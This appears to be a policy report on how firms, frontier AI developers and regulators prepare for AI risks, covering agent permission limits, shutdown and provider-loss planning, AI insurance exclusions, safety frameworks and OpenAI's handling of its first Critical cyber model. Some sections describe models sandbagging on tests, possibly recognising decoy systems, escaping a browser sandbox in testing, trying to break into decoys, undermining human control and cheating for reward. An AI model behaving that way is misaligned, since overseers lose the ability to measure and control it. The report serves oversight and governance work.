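The list of running agents that a firm needs for a quick shutdown should also record who is responsible for each agent, what it may do on its own, what needs approval, what it may never do and when its permissions expire. A manufacturer might let an agent reorder screws worth up to £2,000, require a buyer's approval for more expensive orders, and give it no access to the press controls.

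Requiring a person to approve every action would be simpler but probably less safe, because people who approve hundreds of routine actions a day stop reading them. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reported that Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls to match an application's permissions and potential impact, and does not insist on human approval for every action.

British financial firms already limit what their AI agents can do on their own. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. It found that 80% of firms had deployed agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve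 outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. Firms reported these figures themselves, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, which do not represent the whole sector.

Many firms could not write the list because they do not know which AI agents they are running. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, which reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), also describes "retirement debt", meaning agents that outlive their purpose but keep their passwords and permissions. The CSA's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) describes incidents involving agents as common in enterprises. Giving each agent's permissions an expiry date is a cheap remedy for retirement debt, because an agent loses its access automatically unless someone renews it.

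Limits on an AI agent work best when a separate system enforces them. If a bank only instructs an agent never to pay out more than £2,000, the agent can still pay more if it ignores the instruction or a criminal hijacks it. A payment system that rejects larger payments will stop them whatever the agent was trying to do. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 11% of firms automatically blocked the action when an agent exceeded its scope. 38% required a person's approval, and 24% required a log entry, which on its own would reveal a loss only after it had happened.

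Limits on individual agents also won't catch harm that comes from agents interacting. Researchers at the Wharton business school simulated AI trading programs that reacted to one another. The programs could drift into manipulating prices without communicating, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. A bank therefore also needs an hourly limit on what its agents can do in total. It cannot see other banks' agents, so the regulator has to deal with harm from interactions between banks.

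Preparation looks weakest for shutting AI systems down. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security and related jobs, and 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% reported a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, while 38% had a comprehensive AI policy. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders, all directly involved in AI at their companies, and 21% said they had mature governance for AI agents. That figure may be too high, because these leaders have some reason to rate their own programmes favourably.

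Logs should record what each agent was asked to do, what it did, what permissions it used and who approved it. The firm should store them where the agent cannot alter them. Logs also help with routine problems, such as a supplier disputing an order. Because they can contain patients' or customers' details, the firm has to restrict who reads them and decide when to delete them.

### Losing a provider

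On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, one of the two models, came back on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Customers had done nothing wrong and could not have prevented the shutdown through their contracts with Anthropic.

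Firms can plan for three lengths of absence, each of which has already happened to someone:

| Absence | Case | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three hours | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 3 September 2026 | Staff who can do the urgent work by hand |
| 19 days | Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 | Another model, already tested on the firm's own tasks |
| Permanent | The Los Angeles schools' chatbot in 2024 | Copies of the data and settings, and a way to move them |

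A firm that signs up with a second AI provider as a backup should ask where that provider's model runs as well as who makes it. A second provider might not have helped on 3 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* traced the Grok outage to a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. SpaceX also apologised to the partners that rent computing power from it, which include Anthropic. OpenAI blamed its own routing error, though some people suspected that users of the other services had all rushed to it at once.

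British financial firms would have trouble spreading this risk. Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships they reported, and three account for 54% of their reported relationships with model suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the firms' most important AI systems, yet only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud providers. In its October guidance, which followed its Mills Review of AI in retail finance, the FCA expects firms to keep fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

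The substitute can be an older model from the same company or an open-weight model that the firm runs itself. Anthropic's older models kept working throughout the June suspension. A security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* suggested mixing the newest models with older ones and open-weight ones. Nobody outside the firm can suspend a model it runs itself, so the firm needs its own way to stop that model.

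Small suppliers can disappear. Los Angeles launched a chatbot for its schools, called Ed, in March 2024. By July, the company that built it had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was switched off, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*.

An analyst in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* recommends that a firm decide what to restore first by working out its "minimum viable company", the services and equipment it cannot operate without. For a hospital, that would include dispensing medicines but probably not drafting newsletters. Each critical AI service also depends on things like prompts, settings and the accounts that agents use to log in, which are easy to forget in a backup.

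Practising for the loss of an AI supplier also prepares a firm for losing control of its AI. If a hospital discovers that its agents are ignoring instructions, it has to switch them off, but its managers will hesitate if that means closing the pharmacy. If the hospital has practised working without its supplier for three weeks, its managers can act on a warning even though it may be false.

### Contracts and staff

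According to Lewis Silkin, negotiations over AI contracts increasingly cover audit rights, transparency about how a model behaves, incident management, notice of model updates and liability. A buyer worried about loss of control should add a right to suspend the service immediately, without paying a minimum charge during the suspension, and require the supplier to report serious incidents involving the same model at other customers. It should also get its data, prompts and logs back in a form that another supplier can use.

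凤凰网 reported that only 24% of firms in the British survey said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A large bank can demand better terms, while a smaller customer that has to accept a supplier's standard contract can at least choose a short term.

A firm needs people who can do the work when its AI agents stop, because contracts cannot replace them. If a hospital hands its ordering to agents and disbands the team that used to do it, it will save money only while the agents keep working. The hospital should decide how many people must be able to order medicines by hand, and have them place real orders that way one morning every quarter. This means paying some overtime and accepting a few slow mornings. The practice isn't worthwhile for work that can wait a week, such as market research.

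### Insurance and its exclusions

The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes them, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. A firm with silent cover may not find out whether it is insured until it makes a claim.

Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity, often in their own favour. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI from Verisk, whose policy wordings many American insurers use:

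- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel;
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury;
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional advisers. The exclusion applies to any use of AI, and even to a failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to most kinds of business insurance. In July nobody knew how many insurers had adopted them. Some have reason not to, because Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that it would advise clients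 to use other insurers if they imposed AI exclusions. Verisk is considering a further exclusion for AI agents.

A broadly worded AI exclusion might remove cover for ordinary accidents. Suppose a badly maintained machine injures a factory worker, and a chatbot drafted the maintenance rota. If the policy excludes injuries with any AI involvement, the insurer might refuse a claim it would have paid five years ago. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, advises policyholders to resist such wording.

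Stewarts also found that the victim of a rogue agent's attack is often better insured than the company running the agent, because typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. That company may have to show that the facts fit its policy's definition of a system failure, or that the claim against it alleges a wrongful act of its own. It may also have to persuade the insurer that the agent's "deliberate" attack was not a deliberate act by the company.

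Even a valid claim can pay nothing, depending on how the insurer counts events. Suppose an agent sends 400 wrong payments of £2,000 each, a loss of £800,000, and the firm bears the first £10,000 of any event. The insurer owes £790,000 if the payments count as one event, but nothing if they count as 400, because each loss is below £10,000. The firm should agree on how the policy defines an event before buying it, and its logs may be the deciding evidence in a later dispute.

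Specialist AI insurance exists, but the cover is small compared with the largest possible losses. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. No insurer could pay for a loss of control that ruined both it and its customers, so insurance belongs in the plan for smaller losses, such as those from agents that misdirect payments or damage stock. Applying for cover may also be useful because underwriters ask questions about an AI system and often test it before they agree to insure it.

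### Dividing £6m

These measures compete for funding with each other and with work on present harms. Suppose a bank has £6m for AI risk and four proposals for spending it. The figures are made up. "Benefit" means the average loss a project would prevent, including harm the bank would otherwise do to its customers.

| Project | Cost | Present benefit | Long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bias audits | £2m | £6m | None |
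| B: agent limits and logs | £3m | £5m | £4m |
| C: provider-loss plan | £2m | £1.5m | £4m |
| D: superintelligence study | £1m | None | £0.1m to £10m |

All four would cost £8m, and A, B and C together would cost £7m. The bank can therefore afford only two of A, B and C. Any pair leaves enough for D, so the board can choose the pair first:

| Pair | Cost | Present benefit | Present and long-term benefit |
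|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | £5m | £11m | £15m |
| B and C | £5m | £6.5m | £14.5m |
| A and C | £4m | £7.5m | £11.5m |

A and B win whether or not the board counts long-term benefits, so directors who disagree about superintelligence can all vote for them.

They still disagree about D, but this affects only £1m of spending. The study would be an excellent purchase if its benefit were £10m and a waste if it were £0.1m, so the bank should buy it if its best estimate of the benefit is above the £1m cost. If the bank could buy half of C for half the benefit, the same £1m would bring £2.75m, and D's estimated benefit would have to exceed that.

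C costs £2m, which is £0.5m more than its present benefit, so it is not a no-regret option at these prices. A cheaper version might be, if it had a list of dependencies and a practised manual fallback but no standby provider. With long-term benefits included, C is worth £5.5m, so the board should also ask why the budget is £6m.

### When one estimate takes the whole budget

Suppose D can grow to any size, and its supporters claim that each £1m would reduce the chance of a £10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. Each £1m would then be worth £1bn on average. Six such studies would be worth £6bn, compared with £15m for A and B, so the bank would spend everything on studying superintelligence and nothing on checking whether its lending software discriminates. AlgorithmWatch objected to this kind of calculation.

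Discounting the estimate for uncertainty hardly helps. Even if the board cuts it by 99%, each £1m spent on the study still brings £10m, compared with £3m for each £1m spent on bias audits. The study is worth its cost unless it reduces the risk by less than one in 10 million, and nobody can tell whether it would reduce it by one in 10,000, one in 10 million or not at all.

One remedy is to count only losses that the bank would suffer or cause. If the bank is worth £800m, cutting the chance of losing all of it by one in 10,000 is worth £80,000, which does not justify a £1m study. This method leaves out most of the harm to society, as Bengio and colleagues' point about market failure would suggest, but a bank's private study is a poor way to protect society. Twenty banks could share a £1m study for £50,000 each, and a board that wants to do more can fund researchers from its charitable budget.

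The bank can also cap total spending on speculative projects, for example at £1m. To prevent later disputes, it needs a clear definition of "speculative", such as any project whose highest serious estimate is more than ten times its lowest. D meets that definition because its highest estimate is 100 times its lowest. With the cap in place, the other £5m goes to A and B again.

Even with a cap on D, the bias audits would lose their funding if the board raised the long-term estimates for B and C by more than an eighth, because B and C together would then rank above A and B. Reserving at least £2m for present harms would prevent this. The bank would still need the cap, because an uncapped D would take the remaining £4m. It should set both rules before anyone submits an estimate, when no project's supporters know whom the rules will hurt.

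Both rules have a cost. If the long-term benefits of B and C were twice the estimates, keeping the audits would cost the bank £3.5m in lost benefit. That seems a reasonable price for protection against errors in figures that nobody can check. A firm that comes to trust its long-term estimates can relax the rules at the next annual review.

### Whether small firms should bother

The owner of a ten-person company could fairly object that none of this applies to them. They have no risk register, bargaining power or spare staff, and their supplier will deal with any dangerous model long before they hear about it. The British survey gives this objection some support. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of the most important ones, so organisations like these should do most of the planning.

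The objection holds for superintelligence studies, standby providers and negotiated contracts, but not for limits, because a firm's exposure depends more on what its AI can do than on how many people it employs. A five-person payments company whose AI agent can move customers' money has more to plan for than a building firm with 500 employees and a chatbot that drafts letters.

| Firm | A reasonable minimum |
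|---|---|
| Small firm whose AI only drafts or summarises | Keep its own copies of its data, and read the AI exclusions when renewing insurance |
| Small firm whose agents can pay, order or change records | Also set spending limits at the bank, list the agents on one page and make sure two people can cut off their access |
| Medium-sized manufacturer | Also keep logs, practise running critical machines without AI and plan for the loss of its main provider |
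| Large bank or hospital group | All seven measures, with regular tests and a budget that the board approves |

A firm's sector can move it up this table. A small water company or clinic should plan like a larger business because its customers cannot easily go elsewhere while it recovers from a failure. ISS Governance found that nearly three quarters of the companies disclosing board oversight of AI came from five sectors. Utilities and energy were not among those five, although a failure in either would quickly affect everyone else.

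Small firms may soon be able to buy some of this protection. The American insurer Cowbell plans to start covering small and medium-sized businesses in January 2027 for losses when their AI agents exceed their authority, misdirect transactions or run up huge usage charges, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. A bank spending limit is usually free and would prevent some of the same losses.

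## What frontier developers have committed to and done

A firm that uses AI can switch off a dangerous model, but only the developer can decide not to train it. Anthropic published the first safety framework, a set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Each company writes, interprets and can change its own framework, so the best evidence of a framework's value is what the company does when a model reaches one of its capability thresholds.

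### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a process with five steps:

1. Name a dangerous capability. OpenAI tracks three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, including research on the model itself. Each could plausibly cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
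2. Set thresholds. A "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse. A "Critical" one creates a danger without precedent.
3. Test the model. Automated tests come first, and experts investigate further if necessary. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals.
4. Require safeguards. A model with a High capability needs them before release. One with a Critical capability also needs them while it is still in development.
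5. Decide. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's top management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

In biology, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help to make a known biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI would have to show that users cannot easily bypass its refusals, or that monitoring would catch them in time. A model that could help an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones would reach the Critical threshold, and OpenAI would have to stop development until it had worked out what safeguards were good enough.

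Testing a model's abilities is difficult. Tests can miss abilities that users later discover, so OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In February Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this conclusion relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

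The last step involves a conflict of interest, because the executives who can stop a model are also responsible for selling it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in only eight of 12 policies.

### What happens when AI can improve itself

The three leading developers' safety frameworks all set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the capability most likely to lead to superintelligence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025.

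| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | AI that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that plausibly doubles the pace of progress | AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Response | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards | Carry out a published plan for security, monitoring and outside review | Very strong protection for the model's weights, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |
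| Who decides | Top management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

OpenAI and Google also have lower thresholds. OpenAI's High level covers a model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Google has one threshold for AI that has already sped up progress substantially compared with the past, and another for models capable of enough stealth that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Google then reviews the risk periodically, including the risk from its internal use.

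Anthropic's doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes the methods three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold (3 × 3), and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that this part of the threshold would not apply if AI was doing a great deal of the research but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress had slowed. This is reasonable because Anthropic is trying to detect the start of an acceleration, but AI could take over much of the research before this part of the threshold was met.

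OpenAI has the strictest response on paper. Anthropic's used to be similar. Its 2024 policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, it has only promised to delay a model that crosses this threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead or has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

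This leaves out what may be the most likely case, in which a careless rival is level with Anthropic or just behind. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's researchers thought it better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would break, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

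Anthropic says more than Google about who is accountable. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must both approve any decision to go ahead that the company justifies largely by pointing to the risks other developers' models already pose. Google's governance section is a single paragraph that names no person or committee. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it "thin" and notes the reliance on internal judgement.

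No company has announced that a model has reached its main threshold. In September, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. However, a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### OpenAI's first critical model

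In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the score of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. A model has this capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

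The framework's instruction for this case was short: halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had never written that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis, had pointed out the gap 16 months earlier. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and this is how its expectations compare with what happened:

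| What OpenAI's framework led people to expect | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| An updated framework before any model reached Critical | Announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and rated Astra Critical on 1 September under the old one |
| A halt to development until it had specified safeguards | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, but let other Astra training continue |
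| Safeguards during development | Isolated the model, restricted its network access and monitored every use of it with tools |
| Sufficient safeguards before release | Judged on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient |

Whether OpenAI complied depends on what "specified" means. If an internal list of new security rules was enough, OpenAI could continue the work that met those rules. If it first had to publish a standard for Critical models, it should have stopped all of the work. The framework does not settle which reading is correct, and only OpenAI judged whether it had complied.

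OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The two-week pause cannot be credited entirely to the framework, because it followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved, and that incident might have led OpenAI to pause even without the framework.

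By 1 September there was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate test by experts, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer.

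The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. When tested against attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model, so OpenAI added other filters and limited access to the most advanced features. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left decoy systems within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the decoys might also have left them alone.

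OpenAI's practice has since become stricter than its framework. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power companies have to make. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. By November it was also training its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The threshold made the company act, but it had to design much of the response after the alarm, and a faster-moving danger might not have allowed three weeks for that.

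### OpenAI's safety teams

Somebody has to do this work, and OpenAI has reorganised the people responsible for it repeatedly:

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Working out how to control superintelligence | Set up in July 2023, disbanded in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission to staff and the public | Set up in September 2024, disbanded in February 2026 |
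| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks and planning safeguards | Set up in October 2023, and its status since July 2026 is disputed |

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most ambitious goal, to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on AGI readiness, wrote when he left that October that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

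The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job but that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

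An OpenAI spokesperson denied this account, telling Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that each subject has a different leader, so they disagree largely about whether those leaders still form a team.

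A separate team can keep working on a distant danger while everyone else is trying to finish a product. It can also notice when several small warnings add up to a large one. OpenAI's leaders lacked that overview before the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the Preparedness team still existed, so a separate team was evidently not enough.

Spreading safety work across departments has practical advantages too. Engineers who design a training run can build safeguards into it, whereas a separate safety team may not see the run until it is expensive to change. Anthropic expects many of its safety goals to require collaboration between departments, and OpenAI's new alert system involves its safety, security and research teams at once. But each department may put off safety work in favour of its other responsibilities.

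Superalignment's history suggests that a team's resources and authority matter more than its place on the organisation chart. A company could spread most of the work but make one senior person responsible for seeing every serious warning, with the power to stop a training run. Anthropic comes close with its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job includes approving development decisions and receiving staff complaints. Nobody has compared how well different arrangements prevent accidents, and four teams at one company are too few to settle the question. Still, a board should worry if a safety team disappears and nobody can say who now does each part of its job.

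### Slowing down

By the autumn of 2026, developers were debating how fast they should build more capable models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in a September essay. He presented his November essay as its second part, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and societies make.

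Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the delay was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal, and that no incident had prompted it.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic will extend the pause if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

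Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. He also wants the law to require risk assessments before training and internal use, testing by the government or licensed auditors, and independent assessors with the same access as employees.

The delay will probably postpone dangerous AI capabilities only slightly. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is two to three days. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the two countries would have to agree to slow down. He wants to pause AI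 research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such a deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The estimate of two to three days measures only time, and the delay could be worth much more if Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its next model. Outsiders will find it hard to tell. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or can check when training begins, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Because false statements to investors carry legal risk, even this sceptical account accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

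### Limits measured by perplexity

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing a limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control even of a well-aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. They left open who would enforce the limits.

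OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 each time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

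Perplexity has some attractions as a safety measure, because anyone with access to a model can calculate it on any text, and it improves gradually, which makes it easier to set a limit in advance. But two companies' scores may not be comparable. Suppose one company's model treats each word as a single token and gives the correct one a probability of 1/16, while another company's model splits each word into two tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 1/4. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/16, so they predict equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second 4. To compare scores, the companies would have to agree on the same text and the same unit, such as a word or a character.

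OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model that learns to work through a problem for hours can become much better at hacking without getting better at predicting the next word. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

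Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure, but argued that it leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. That would be unfortunate because reinforcement learning can also teach a model to earn its reward by cheating.

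Perplexity alone would therefore be a poor trigger, but it might work as one of several. For instance, a developer might have to produce a safety case whenever its model reached either a set perplexity or a set score on tests of hacking and AI research. OpenAI's suggestion for the first limit is more promising. To cross it, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model, which is closer to what they need to know than how well it predicts text.

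### The price of going first

Both companies say competition makes it costly to be careful alone. A made-up example shows how. Two developers are each deciding whether to delay a model for safety work. Each delay makes a disaster less likely, which is worth £1bn to both companies. A company that delays alone loses £3bn of business to its rival. If both delay, each loses only £0.5bn, because customers have nowhere else to go. One company's overall gain or loss is then:

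| | Rival delays | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | +£1.5bn | −£2bn |
| Company goes ahead | +£4bn | £0 |

Each company makes more by going ahead, whatever its rival does, so neither delays. Both end up with nothing when they could have had £1.5bn each. An agreement would help only if each company could check that the other was keeping to it.

The result depends on how much business a company loses by delaying alone. If the loss were less than £0.5bn, each company would do better to delay, regardless of what the other did. Nobody has measured the real figure, and the evidence is mixed.

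Some evidence suggests that safety measures set developers back substantially. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. Amodei also said that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of its lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules, and estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Companies gain some credit by describing their sacrifices, but Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

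The frameworks also show that developers take competitive pressure seriously. Besides Anthropic's conditional promises, OpenAI's framework has since 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. Fortune (2025) reported that the new policy divided safety experts. Google's framework allows it to consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available when it decides if a release is acceptable. Each clause is defensible on its own, but together they could let one careless company lower safety standards for all developers.

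Other evidence suggests that companies can be more cautious than they sometimes imply. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 without any agreement, though OpenAI did so after a very public failure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November stock market listing, less than a month after telling investors about the delay. Its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei's essay appeared, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic also kept releasing new models throughout the autumn, so it has not yet learned how many customers it would lose if a model were late.

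Caution can also help a developer recruit. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Safety frameworks have spread to 12 companies, which supports Amodei, but Anthropic has weakened its own framework, which supports his critics.

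The six-week delay shows why voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. Amodei calls it "very substantial" for one company in a close race, but the AI Futures Project estimates it gives everyone else only two or three more days. If every leading developer delayed by six weeks, each would lose less business to the others and the world would gain more time. This is the main argument for requiring such delays by law. Independent assessors inside the companies could check what outsiders currently have to take on trust.

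## What regulators and governments are preparing

Requiring developers to delay takes a law, inspectors who understand the models and enough information to know when to act. A regulator preparing for long-term AI risks has five tasks:

| Task | What it involves | How long it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Check its powers | Compare what the law covers with what AI now does | Months to check, years if the law has to change |
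| Get information | Collect incident reports, survey firms and test models | Months under existing powers |
| Build technical staff | Hire and train people who can question a developer's evidence | A year or more |
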